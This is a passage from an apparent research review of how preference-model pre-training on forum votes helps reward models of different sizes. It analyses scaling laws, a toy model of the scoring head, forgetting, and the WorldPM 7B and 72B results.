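The answer can also depend on when in training the comparison takes place. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compares very small language models trained on synthetic data and then Wikipedia text with models that skipped the synthetic data. The largest lead from the synthetic data was 1.44 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at 150,000 parameters, 2.83 at 690,000 and 3.56 at 3.4 million. The larger models reached their peak lead sooner, after 1,000 steps instead of 5,000, and also lost it sooner. A comparison early in training, like the one at 500 pairs in the 2021 work, could therefore show the benefit of pre-training growing more with model size than a comparison of the finished models would.

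For reward models, the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in 2026 has no term for pre-training. It relates the improvement a language model can get from a reward model to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. An auxiliary stage could enter this law as a multiplier on M, much as text pre-training multiplies Python data, but because M is inside a logarithm, even a large multiplier would have a modest effect. If we ignore the law's constants and assume that M, rather than K, limits the improvement, a stage that made 500 comparisons as useful as 5,000 would raise the attainable improvement by about 17%. Making the multiplier 2.4 times larger, as the Python law does for a model ten times the size, would add only about 5% more.

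## Why might a larger model gain more, or less, when labels are few?

A scaling law can describe how transfer changes with model size without explaining it. If larger models gain more from PMP when labels are scarce, it may be because they already have useful internal features, learn more from the auxiliary data, forget less between stages or have more weights to fit when they learn to score. But there are equally plausible reasons to expect larger models to gain less, and some of the same evidence supports both sides.

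### Larger models may already have the right features

A feature is a pattern in a model's internal numbers that tracks some property of the text, such as whether an answer addresses the question. If a large model has already learned such features from ordinary text, PMP only has to connect them to a score, and noisy forum votes may be enough for that. PMP can't make this connection in a small model that lacks the features.

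Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom a model needs to learn a new task. Instead of adjusting every parameter, they adjusted only d numbers, and a fixed random projection P spread those adjustments across the whole model:

new parameters = original parameters + P(d adjustable numbers)

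The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. It was estimated for two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models. The two tasks were spotting paraphrases, with about 3,700 training examples, and spotting duplicate questions, with about 363,000.

| Model | Paraphrases | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
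| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model needed fewer adjustable numbers in every case, and a wider set of models showed the same general trend. When Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-Base, its intrinsic dimension on six tasks also kept falling as pre-training continued, although it never saw those tasks during pre-training. The comparison across sizes is harder to interpret, because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

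These results support the premise that larger models start closer to a new task. They don't show that larger models gain more from an auxiliary stage, since a model that is already close may not need one.

PMP can also connect the score to the wrong features. Askell and colleagues found that PMP on comparisons alone, without the language-modelling objective, transferred poorly. They suspected the models had learned "trivial" features such as text length. Larger models might avoid this more easily because they have better features available, but that is a guess.

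### Larger models may learn more from the auxiliary data

Perhaps all the models start with usable features, but the larger ones learn more during the auxiliary stage. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They collected 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They had another language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued pre-training OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on either these rewrites or plain paraphrases, keeping the amount of text about each document the same.

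The rewrites gave the 1-billion-parameter model little advantage over paraphrases. An advantage appeared at 7 billion parameters and grew with size. The benefit of the rewrites therefore depended on model size, but the experiment measured how well the models learned the contents of the documents, not how many labels they later needed for a different task.

One reason small models might learn less is that different parts of the data compete for their limited capacity. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network that learns a mixture of tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature improves performance on that task. A network of width N ends up with the N features that have the highest utility.

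Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and each has three features worth 10, 5 and 2. Multiplying each feature's worth by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 9, 4.5 and 1.8 for the common task and 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the rare one. A network of width three learns only the common task, however long it trains, while a network of width four also learns the rare task's best feature.

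To check this in language models, Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks into the pre-training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Smaller models made some progress when an example appeared, then lost it as training on ordinary text changed their parameters.

PMP might involve a similar competition, because each model learned to predict the better text as well as to compare the two. If subtle signs of a good answer have low utility, a small model may never keep them. Giving comparisons more weight should then help small models in particular. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more of a task may be more efficient than making it larger. However, their theory is about what a model can learn from unlimited data and gives no formula for the number of labels needed afterwards.

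The 52-billion-parameter model of 2021 transferred best even though it predicted votes less well than expected for its size. So learning more from the auxiliary data can't fully explain a larger model's gain, if "learning more" means predicting more of the votes correctly.

### Larger models may forget less between stages

Training on new data often damages what a model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. This could reduce the benefit of PMP at two points. The auxiliary stage could damage language features from general pre-training, and fine-tuning could then erase what the model learned from forum votes. If small models forget more at either point, they will gain less from PMP.

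*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) reports evidence mostly from image classifiers. After learning a second set of image categories, a pre-trained model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on the first set, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones did not clearly forget less.

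For language models, Bethune and colleagues fitted a law for the rise in loss on the original pre-training data:

rise in loss = A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of old data mixed into fine-tuning. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers α is 0.74, so making a model ten times larger cuts forgetting by a factor of about 5.5, apart from the small constant E. B is 544, so mixing in 1% of old data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

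Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also found that larger models forgot less among models with equal pre-training loss, and that repeating old data mattered more than size. They think the cause is spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the same model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. The smallest reward model in 2021 had been pre-trained on well over 17,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on fewer than 20, so any difference in forgetting may have come from their training history as well as their size.

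The amount of new data per parameter also matters. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that forgetting in the Pythia models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of loss) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the largest models had seen very little new data for their size, and they forgot more when trained on more of it. PMP had the same imbalance, with up to 2,600 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 0.65 for the largest.

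Other results conflict with the idea that size protects against forgetting:

- *CapTrack* (2026) describes no consistent relation between model size and forgetting across most of the abilities it covers.
- In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size had to give up earlier abilities to do well on a new science task.
- Luo and colleagues found that forgetting became worse as models grew, according to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). Their models had 1 to 7 billion parameters, as *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes.

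Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers define forgetting, since a larger model has more ability to lose. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) offers another reason: the effect of scale depends on how much a network changes its internal features during training.

Forgetting during fine-tuning also fits the 2021 result poorly. A model has little time to forget in about 16 updates. If small models were losing what PMP had taught them, they should have started with a benefit and lost it as fine-tuning continued, but they showed no benefit at 500 pairs. Forgetting during PMP is more plausible because that stage was much longer, but the language-modelling objective probably gave some protection, much as repeating old data does.

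An early stage of training can also make later learning harder, even if the model forgets nothing important. Harwani and Zheng (2026) call this primacy bias in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They trained small image networks on random labels, then on mostly real ones. Narrow networks never caught up with networks that had seen real labels from the start, while wide ones almost did. PMP could likewise teach a small model something useful but make it less able to adapt, leaving little net gain. But forum votes are much closer to the target task than random labels are, so the harm should be smaller.

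### A toy model of the scoring head

The last explanation is that a larger model has more weights to learn in a new value head. The head scores a response by multiplying each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adding the results, so it has 512 weights in the 13-million-parameter model of 2021 and 8,192 in the 52-billion-parameter one.

Suppose the rest of the model is frozen, one set of head weights is correct, and each preference pair reveals the exact difference between the two correct scores, which is far more than a real label reveals. Each pair then gives one equation, so 500 pairs leave 12 directions undetermined in the smaller head and 7,692 in the larger one.

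Let d be the number of weights and n the number of pairs, with n no larger than d. If pairs vary equally in all directions, a head that starts from zero recovers a share n/d of the correct weights, measured by squared length. Now suppose PMP supplies a starting direction whose cosine with the correct direction is c. The head already has a share c², and the labels recover n/d of the rest:

s = c² + (1 − c²) · n/d

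accuracy = 1 − arccos(√s) / 180°

With c = 0.5, the starting direction alone ranks 67% of new pairs correctly. Using the same c for every size gives these results.

| Weights in the head | Pairs | Accuracy from zero | Accuracy from the PMP start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 500 | 95.1% | 95.8% | 0.7 points |
| 2,048 | 500 | 66.5% | 72.9% | 6.4 points |
| 8,192 | 500 | 57.9% | 68.3% | 10.4 points |
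| 512 | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 8,192 | 5,000 | 78.5% | 81.8% | 3.3 points |

This looks a lot like the 2021 pattern. The small model gains almost nothing, while the large one gains a lot at 500 pairs but less at 5,000. The formula also gives the number of labels saved, c² · (d − n). At 500 pairs, PMP saves 3 labels for the smallest head and 1,923 for the largest.

The calculation is only an illustration, and one of its predictions is badly wrong. Without PMP, it predicts 95% for the 13-million-parameter model and 58% for the 52-billion-parameter one, but larger reward models are generally more accurate. So the raw number of weights can't determine how many labels a model needs.

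Internal states don't vary equally in all directions, so the effective dimension, meaning the number of directions that matter in practice, may be much lower than the width. A common way to count these directions is to square the sum of their variances and divide by the sum of the squared variances. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i, the count is about 28 for a width of 512 and 56 for a width of 8,192. A sixteenfold difference in width then becomes a twofold difference in effective dimension, and 500 pairs would be plenty for either model.

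Effective dimension could fall as models grow. If we put the intrinsic dimensions for paraphrases into the toy model, with 100 labels and the same c, PMP saves 199 labels for RoBERTa-Base and only 27 for RoBERTa-Large, so the smaller model gains more. Those dimensions describe changes to a whole model rather than to its head, and come from a different task, so the numbers don't apply to reward models. But they show that either size can gain more in the toy model, depending on whether effective dimension rises or falls with scale.

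The quality of the starting direction also matters. If PMP gives larger models a higher c, they could gain more even at the same effective dimension. A bad starting direction can increase the number of labels a model needs. When Askell and colleagues pre-trained models on an artificial ranking of symbols that differed too much from the target ranking, the models learned the target more slowly than without PMP.

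### Why a larger model might need the auxiliary stage less

Larger models may gain less from auxiliary training because model size can substitute for it. A large model may have already learned what a helpful answer looks like during general pre-training, while a small one may still need to learn it from millions of forum votes.

For example, in a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on synthetic textbooks covering the background knowledge needed to understand their documents. Accuracy on questions about that background rose by 10.7 points for the 1-billion-parameter model (from 43.8% to 54.5%) and by 4.1 points for the 7-billion one (from 68.6% to 72.7%). The training removed 19% of the smaller model's errors and 13% of the larger one's, so the larger model's smaller gain isn't simply due to having fewer mistakes left to fix.

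The same researchers found that larger models gained more from rewrites of new documents and less from textbooks on background knowledge. This is probably because the documents were new to every model, whereas the larger models had already learned much of the background. In forum data, the answers are familiar but most of the votes are new, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

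Two other experiments suggest that a larger model can substitute for mixing in data from another stage of training. Harwani and Zheng mixed examples of the later task into early training and looked for the smallest share of updates that restored 90% of the performance of a model trained on that task first. Their smallest text classifiers needed 20% to 30%, while the largest needed little or none. Bethune and colleagues found that mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning could improve performance on the target text, especially for small models. The transfer law from text to Python also treats model size as a substitute for data, but for target data rather than data from an auxiliary stage.

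A larger model may also gain less from PMP because it can learn enough from the labels themselves. Suppose PMP is worth 1,000 extra labels to every model. A small model that is still improving quickly at 500 labels would benefit a lot from the extra 1,000, while a large model that has already learned most of the task from 500 would barely improve.

Finally, accuracy near its ceiling has little room to rise. If PMP removes a quarter of the errors at every size, a small model at 60% accuracy gains 10 points, while a large one at 90% gains only 2.5. Noisy labels lower the ceiling, because no model can reliably predict a choice that an annotator might have made either way. A smaller accuracy gain for large models would therefore not prove that they learned less from PMP.

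### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations could account for the same curve of gain against model size, so measuring more sizes would not be enough to tell them apart. Experiments that change one part of the process would be more informative.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models already have the features | Before PMP, freeze each model and train only a scoring head on plentiful target labels | Large models score well and small ones do not, and a short PMP stage is enough for the large ones |
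| Larger models learn more from auxiliary data | Compare models of different sizes after each reaches the same accuracy on held-out forum votes | The difference in gain largely disappears |
| Larger models forget less | Mix old text into PMP, and forum pairs into fine-tuning | Small models improve most |
| Larger heads have more to estimate | After PMP, keep the model but reset its scoring head | Large models lose most of their gain |
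| Size substitutes for PMP | At a fixed size, vary the amount of general pre-training | More general pre-training reduces the gain from PMP |

PMP also changes the rest of the model, so the head-reset experiment would remove the starting direction but leave any improved features in place. If the large model kept most of its gain after the reset, the toy model would be wrong about where the benefit comes from, even though it reproduces the 2021 pattern well.

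Researchers could run most of these experiments on open models available in several sizes. Varying the amount of general pre-training is harder, but some developers release versions saved partway through training. Researchers could use those to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how much text it was trained on per parameter.

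## Does the pattern hold for reward models of 7 and 72 billion parameters?

Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2021 comparison using modern models. They fine-tuned reward models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on human and machine labels, with and without first pre-training them on 15 million forum comparisons. The larger model gained slightly more from the forum data than the smaller one when fine-tuned on 7,000 labels, but less when fine-tuned on 800,000.

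That resembles the 2021 pattern, but the larger model's lead comes entirely from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The lead also depends on a statistical correction for writing style. Without that correction, the smaller model gains more at every label budget.

### Fifteen million comparisons

Wang and colleagues call their auxiliary stage WorldPM, short for world preference modelling. To choose the data, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora, so they used only Stack Exchange. Training on its mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so a model can apparently learn fairly general preferences from a narrow subject.

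They then trained three language models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B below). Each model made one pass through the 15 million pairs, which contain about 30 billion tokens. The 2021 stage covered a similar amount of text but made about 20 times as many parameter updates, because its batches were much smaller. WorldPM used only comparisons, which had transferred poorly in 2021 but here improved most later scores.

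Wang and colleagues compared learning rates and batch sizes on the 7B model and used the same settings for every size. If this distorted the size comparison, it probably favoured the 7B model.

### What the models learned before fine-tuning

The first results are for models trained on forum votes but not on target labels. A reward model trained on neither has a random value head, so its accuracy is close to chance. We can therefore treat these results as rough estimates of the gain from pre-training with no target labels, although Wang and colleagues plotted loss rather than accuracy.

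They used 12 test sets of three kinds:

- Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, drifts off the topic or leaves something out.
- Objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, mostly on mathematics, programming and difficult knowledge questions.
- Subjective tests use the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

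On the adversarial tests, loss followed a power law at all three sizes, so each doubling of the forum data cut it by roughly the same proportion. Small models can evidently learn something useful from forum votes.

Model size mattered much more on the objective tests. The 1.5B model failed to generalise to any of the six. The 7B model improved slightly on one programming test and one instruction-following test, but its loss rose on harder ones, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six. Loss can rise without accuracy falling, because the Bradley–Terry loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Still, the 1.5B result is the best modern parallel to the small models of 2021 that did not appear to benefit.

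Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning that an ability appears only above a certain size. With three sizes, each about five to ten times as large as the last, an ability that appeared suddenly would look much the same as one that developed gradually.

On the subjective tests, loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. The 7B and 72B models performed about equally well.

### Length, formatting and the style correction

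The subjective results were probably poor because people and AI judges often prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers, while WorldPM gradually learned to rely less on length and formatting. Early in training, the models ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time when forum users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level while the second kept rising. The models' choices also tended to correlate less with length both as data increased and as models got larger.

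In the model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the developers add that a subjective score averages many qualities. If a model improves on some and gets worse on others, the average may hardly change.

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues replaced the difference between two reward scores with a combined score:

R = α · (difference in reward) + β · (differences in style)

The style differences are in length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. For each test, α and β are the weights that best predicted its own labels. With this correction, the 72B model predicted the preferences of chatbot users and trained annotators better than the 7B model did, but it remained slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's. More forum data still brought no clear improvement on any of these tests.

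If the wrong answers in a test tend to be longer, the correction does more than remove a bias, because β can rank many pairs correctly regardless of the reward model's scores. A badly biased model can therefore look much better after correction, which matters a great deal when comparing models of different sizes.

### Gains after fine-tuning

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B and 72B models on three label sets, with and without WorldPM. They made at least two passes over each set and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. This setup is closer to a developer's situation than the one behind the 2021 result at 500 pairs. They also tested the models on benchmarks from other sources, so the results show whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar material.

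The published changes are relative, so a rise from 70.50% to 78.76% appears as 11.72%. The table below gives gains in accuracy points, calculated from the published scores and averaged over 18 reward-model tests. "Corrected" means with the style correction, and "raw" means without it.

| Label budget | 7B, corrected | 72B, corrected | 7B, raw | 72B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
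| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 800,000 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The size interaction in the corrected scores is +0.6 points at 7,000 labels, +0.3 at 100,000 and −1.0 at 800,000. In the raw scores, it is negative at all three label counts. With 800,000 labels, WorldPM lowered the 72B model's corrected score on seven of the 18 tests and the 7B model's on one.

WorldPM gives one score for each model on each test, so a lead of 0.6 points is weak evidence. Its smallest label budget is also 14 times the 500 pairs at which the 2021 researchers found the clearest difference between model sizes, so it doesn't show what happens when labels are that scarce.

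### Where the larger model gains more

The results at 7,000 labels are clearer when split by type of test than when averaged. These figures are also calculated from the published scores.

| Type of test | Number of tests | 7B, corrected | 72B, corrected | 7B, raw | 72B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial | 3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Safety | 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
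| Subjective | 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With the correction, the 72B model gained more than the 7B model only on the objective tests. These make up eight of the 18 tests, so they strongly influence the overall average. If we give each of the four types of test equal weight, the 72B model loses its overall lead and both models gain 2.7 points.

The objective result is more robust, because the larger model is ahead with or without the correction. It is also easy to explain. After fine-tuning on 7,000 labels without WorldPM, the 72B model averaged 69.7% on the objective tests and the 7B model averaged 67.3%. The 72B model did worse on two of them, one in mathematics and one in programming. A language model ten times the size probably knows much more about these subjects than that, but 7,000 judgements of helpfulness probably did not teach it to base its scores on what it knew.

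| Training | 7B, objective tests | 72B, objective tests | Lead of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 labels | 67.3% | 69.7% | 2.4 points |
| WorldPM, then 7,000 labels | 69.9% | 74.9% | 5.0 points |
| 800,000 labels | 72.4% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

WorldPM doubled the larger model's lead, and a much bigger label set without WorldPM had about the same effect. This fits the idea that a large model already has the right features and needs enough comparisons to connect them to a score. Large reward models may commonly perform weakly without WorldPM or a large label set. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes only marginal gains from scaling ordinary reward models, which output a single score, from 7 or 8 billion parameters to 70 billion.

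Most Stack Exchange questions concern programming or mathematics, as do most of the objective tests. Another possible explanation, then, is that a larger model has simply learned more about judging technical answers. If so, training on forum votes about other subjects might not give it an advantage.

The comparison is complicated by the 72B model's high starting scores on some tests, which left it little room to improve. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the 7B model rose from 88.0% to 96.4%, while the 72B model started at 96.7% and could not have gained more than 3.3 points. Without that test, the average gain on objective tests is 1.8 points for the 7B model and 5.7 for the 72B model. The 72B model also started above 92% on three of the four safety tests, so its small gain there doesn't show that it learned less about safety from WorldPM.

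Wang and colleagues conclude that the 72B model gained more than the 7B model on objective tests. This is true at 7,000 and 100,000 labels, but at 800,000 the 7B model had the larger corrected gain, 1.6 points compared with 0.8 for the 72B model.

### Why the raw scores favour the smaller model

Most of the reversal comes from the adversarial tests. In one of them, the reward model has to choose between a chat response and a version with factual errors. The 7B model fine-tuned on 7,000 labels without WorldPM got 51.9% of these pairs right, barely better than guessing, and WorldPM raised that to 65.1%. With the style correction, the same two models scored 78.3% and 82.2%. The gain from WorldPM shrinks from 13 points to 4 because the correction already fixes most of the errors made by the model without WorldPM.

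The 72B model had less to repair. Without WorldPM it scored 77.5% on the same test before correction and 81.0% after it.

So the small model seems to have benefited mainly because it stopped scoring style as quality. Whether that should count depends on what the comparison is for. The corrected scores better measure how well a model judges content. The raw scores are closer to what a developer gets, because a reward model in use has no test labels to calculate a correction from. A developer could penalise length in some other way, but then the small model would need WorldPM less.

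Wang and colleagues write that the uncorrected findings align with the corrected ones overall. This holds for whether WorldPM helps, since the average gain is positive in every case, but not for which model size it helps more.

### The three label sets differ in more than size

The labels differ in kind as well as number, so the fall in the larger model's gain from 3.3 points to 0.3 may not be due only to having more of them. The 7,000 pairs come from HelpSteer2, in which trained annotators rated responses under detailed guidelines and quality control. The 100,000 come from UltraFeedback, which an AI model labelled. The 800,000 come from a mixture assembled by the RLHFlow project.

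Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, list the contents of a mixture of about 849,000 pairs from the same project. It is probably close to the mixture used with WorldPM, but may not be identical. About 40% of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, so the two larger label sets are unlikely to be independent. Another 19% come from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. The mixture also includes some 50,000 pairs about code and 93,000 from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which consists of Reddit votes.

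A label set like this would teach a large model much of what it could have learned from Stack Exchange. Its gain from WorldPM on objective tests could then vanish because of what the labels cover, even if the number of labels made no difference. Wang and colleagues could have separated the effect of coverage from the effect of number by fine-tuning on random subsets of a single label set, but they did not.

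Fine-tuning can also undo what a model learned from the forum votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on the test of factual errors in chat, with the style correction. After fine-tuning on any of the three sets, the 72B model scored between 79% and 85%, so its larger size did not prevent this forgetting between stages. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easily disrupted, and that a model's final score drifts towards what the labels alone would have produced.

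### How much forum data did the larger model need?

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the 72B model saved after training on 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs, using the two smaller label sets. Five million pairs brought substantial gains, and the average on objective tests kept improving with more. Scores from AI judges fluctuated, but more forum data generally helped.

During pre-training, the 72B model's loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model learned a more general representation of preferences. The drop happened in one run, and much of the benefit to fine-tuning had appeared well before it.

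Without the same experiment on the 7B model, we can't tell whether a larger model needs more auxiliary data to benefit fully from it. That need was one possible reason the largest model of 2021 fell short of the trend in predicting votes.

### Choosing and training with the reward models

Accuracy on test pairs matters only if it leads to better language models. Wang and colleagues first tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. They set N to 64, and AI judges scored the chosen responses on two benchmarks, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, with and without each benchmark's style correction. The gains from WorldPM, averaged over these four scores, were as follows.

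| Label budget | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 800,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The smaller reward model gained more at 7,000 labels, but this is not a fair comparison of sizes. The 7B reward model chose among responses from a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the 72B one among responses from a 72-billion-parameter language model. Without WorldPM, the responses chosen by the 7B reward model scored 65.9 on Arena Hard and those chosen by the 72B one scored 88.5, which left the larger model much less room for improvement. In a separate test, before fine-tuning, both reward models chose among the same language model's responses, and the 72B one did significantly better on Arena Hard. That test had no version without WorldPM, so it doesn't show how much either model gained from it.

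In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They used two 72B reward models fine-tuned on Alibaba's own preference data, only one of which had gone through WorldPM.

| Benchmark | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (internal) | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Code (internal) | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Open questions (internal) | 70.3 | 71.4 |
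| Creative writing (internal) | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions (internal) | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |

Every score rose, and the gain in code was nearly 8 points. This is good evidence that forum votes can still help a large reward model in a real training pipeline. It doesn't show whether larger models gain more, because there was no smaller reward model to compare. The gains in accuracy can't replace that comparison, because a more accurate reward model can train a worse model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for creative writing at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The kind with higher accuracy on fixed test pairs trained the worse writer in seven of eight matched comparisons.

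### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 7B–72B comparison. The four models that Wang and colleagues released all have 72 billion parameters, so anyone replicating it would have to repeat the forum stage at 7B. Other researchers have mostly used the released models as they are, for example as a baseline in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025).

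The closest follow-up is by Fan and colleagues, who replaced forum votes with unlabelled web pages about mathematics. They trained reward models to score the true continuation of a passage above continuations taken from elsewhere. They ran this stage on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, but tested its effect on later fine-tuning only at 3 billion. Fine-tuning on a mixture of preference datasets raised that model's RewardBench 2 score by 10.4 points after the web-text stage and by 6.5 points without it.

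A third version skipped the web-text stage but started from a language model already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuning raised its score by 13.1 points. The benefit of an extra training stage therefore has to be judged against the model a developer would otherwise start from. If instruction training helps large models more than small ones, it could remove a difference in benefit between model sizes that appears when the comparison starts from base models.

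## Does the answer depend on what the reward model is pre-trained to do?

The answer may depend on the pre-training task. In both studies where larger models gained more on at least some tests, the auxiliary data was forum votes. When researchers trained reward models to tell language models apart, or to write pairs of responses, the larger model gained less or about the same. But the newer size comparisons used at least 150,000 labels and only models above 1 billion parameters, so they don't test the 2021 claim about small models with 500 pairs.

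### Good or bad instead of better or worse

Askell and colleagues tried forum votes in two forms. The obvious form is ranked: answer A got more votes than answer B, so A should score higher. For their main experiments they used a binary form, which splits the pair into two judgements and puts a label in front of each text:

"GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A"

"BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B"

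Binary pre-training gave about 5 points more accuracy than ranked pre-training after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2 points more after 5,000, on average across the tests. This surprised some of the researchers, since a reward model's job is to rank.

With ranked pairs, the loss depends on r(A) − r(B), so the model has to score every text on one scale. With binary pairs, the loss depends on r(GOOD: A) − r(BAD: A), so anything the text adds to both scores cancels out. The model therefore learns which texts should be labelled "GOOD", but not how high A should score relative to B.

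Askell and colleagues think binary pre-training has an advantage because it leaves less to undo during fine-tuning. The order that suits forum answers may be quite wrong for summaries or moral judgements, and a model that has learned it firmly must then "unscramble" it.

There are at least two other possible explanations. The binary dataset contains twice as many pairs, so if both versions made a single pass, the binary one had twice as many parameter updates. The format may also have helped, because in four of the seven tests the fine-tuning pairs consist of one text with two different labels attached, which is close to the format of the binary pre-training data.

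### A test with 676 symbols

To test the unscrambling idea, the researchers needed data with a known correct ranking. They made 676 symbols from pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and put them in a random order. Each training text was one symbol repeated several times, and a text was better than another if its symbol was nearer the top of the order.

They then pre-trained models on scrambled copies of this ranking, made with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and fine-tuned them on the original ranking. Another model learned only which symbols belonged in the top half and which in the bottom half.

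Models pre-trained on more scrambled rankings needed more fine-tuning data, and beyond some point of scrambling they did worse than a model with no pre-training. The model pre-trained only to tell the two halves of the ranking apart did about as well as the one pre-trained on a ranking with 40 swaps.

The number of swaps in that last result gives a rough estimate of how many pairs of symbols each version put in the right order. For the two halves, the estimate below assumes that any pair within the same half has a 50% chance of being in the right order.

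| What the model learned first | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Ranking with 10 swaps | 98% |
| Ranking with 40 swaps | 93% |
| Ranking with 160 swaps | 77% |
| Ranking with 640 swaps | 55% |
| Top half or bottom half only | 75% |

Knowing the two halves was about as useful as the ranking with 40 swaps. If only the amount of correct information mattered, it should have been about as useful as the ranking with 160. A wrong order therefore seems to do more harm than a missing one, as the unscrambling explanation predicts.

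We can't tell from this explanation which model size should benefit more. A larger model probably learns the auxiliary ranking more accurately and so has more to unlearn, but it may also unlearn faster. The 2021 comparison of seven model sizes used only the binary form, so we don't know whether ranked pairs would have produced the same pattern.

### Adding language modelling to the comparisons

The other important choice in 2021 was to train on two losses at once:

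total loss = λ · (comparison loss) + μ · (language-modelling loss on the better text)

Askell and colleagues set both weights to 1. To see what each part contributed, they pre-trained on Reddit data with only the comparisons, only the language modelling, both, or neither, then fine-tuned on summaries and HellaSwag.

Language modelling alone did about as well as no auxiliary stage, so the benefit of PMP did not come simply from training on more text. Combining language modelling with comparisons did best. The paper is inconsistent about comparisons alone. In the main discussion, they help when fine-tuning data is scarce but hurt as it grows, whereas in a figure caption they are typically worse than no auxiliary stage.

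If the main discussion is right, pre-training on comparisons alone could help a developer with 500 labels and hurt one with tens of thousands. WorldPM worked without the language-modelling loss, so whether that loss is needed probably depends on the data and training settings.

### From votes to authorship

Votes may not be necessary. In another experiment, Askell and colleagues kept the more popular Reddit text in each pair but replaced the less popular one with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters, so the reward model had to recognise human writing instead of popular writing.

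Pre-training on pairs of human-written and machine-written text transferred much better to HellaSwag than pre-training on ordinary Reddit pairs, and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on the Ethics datasets. This is likely because HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries are also machine-written. But the pairs are easy to make, because almost any good human text can be paired with a machine-written alternative.

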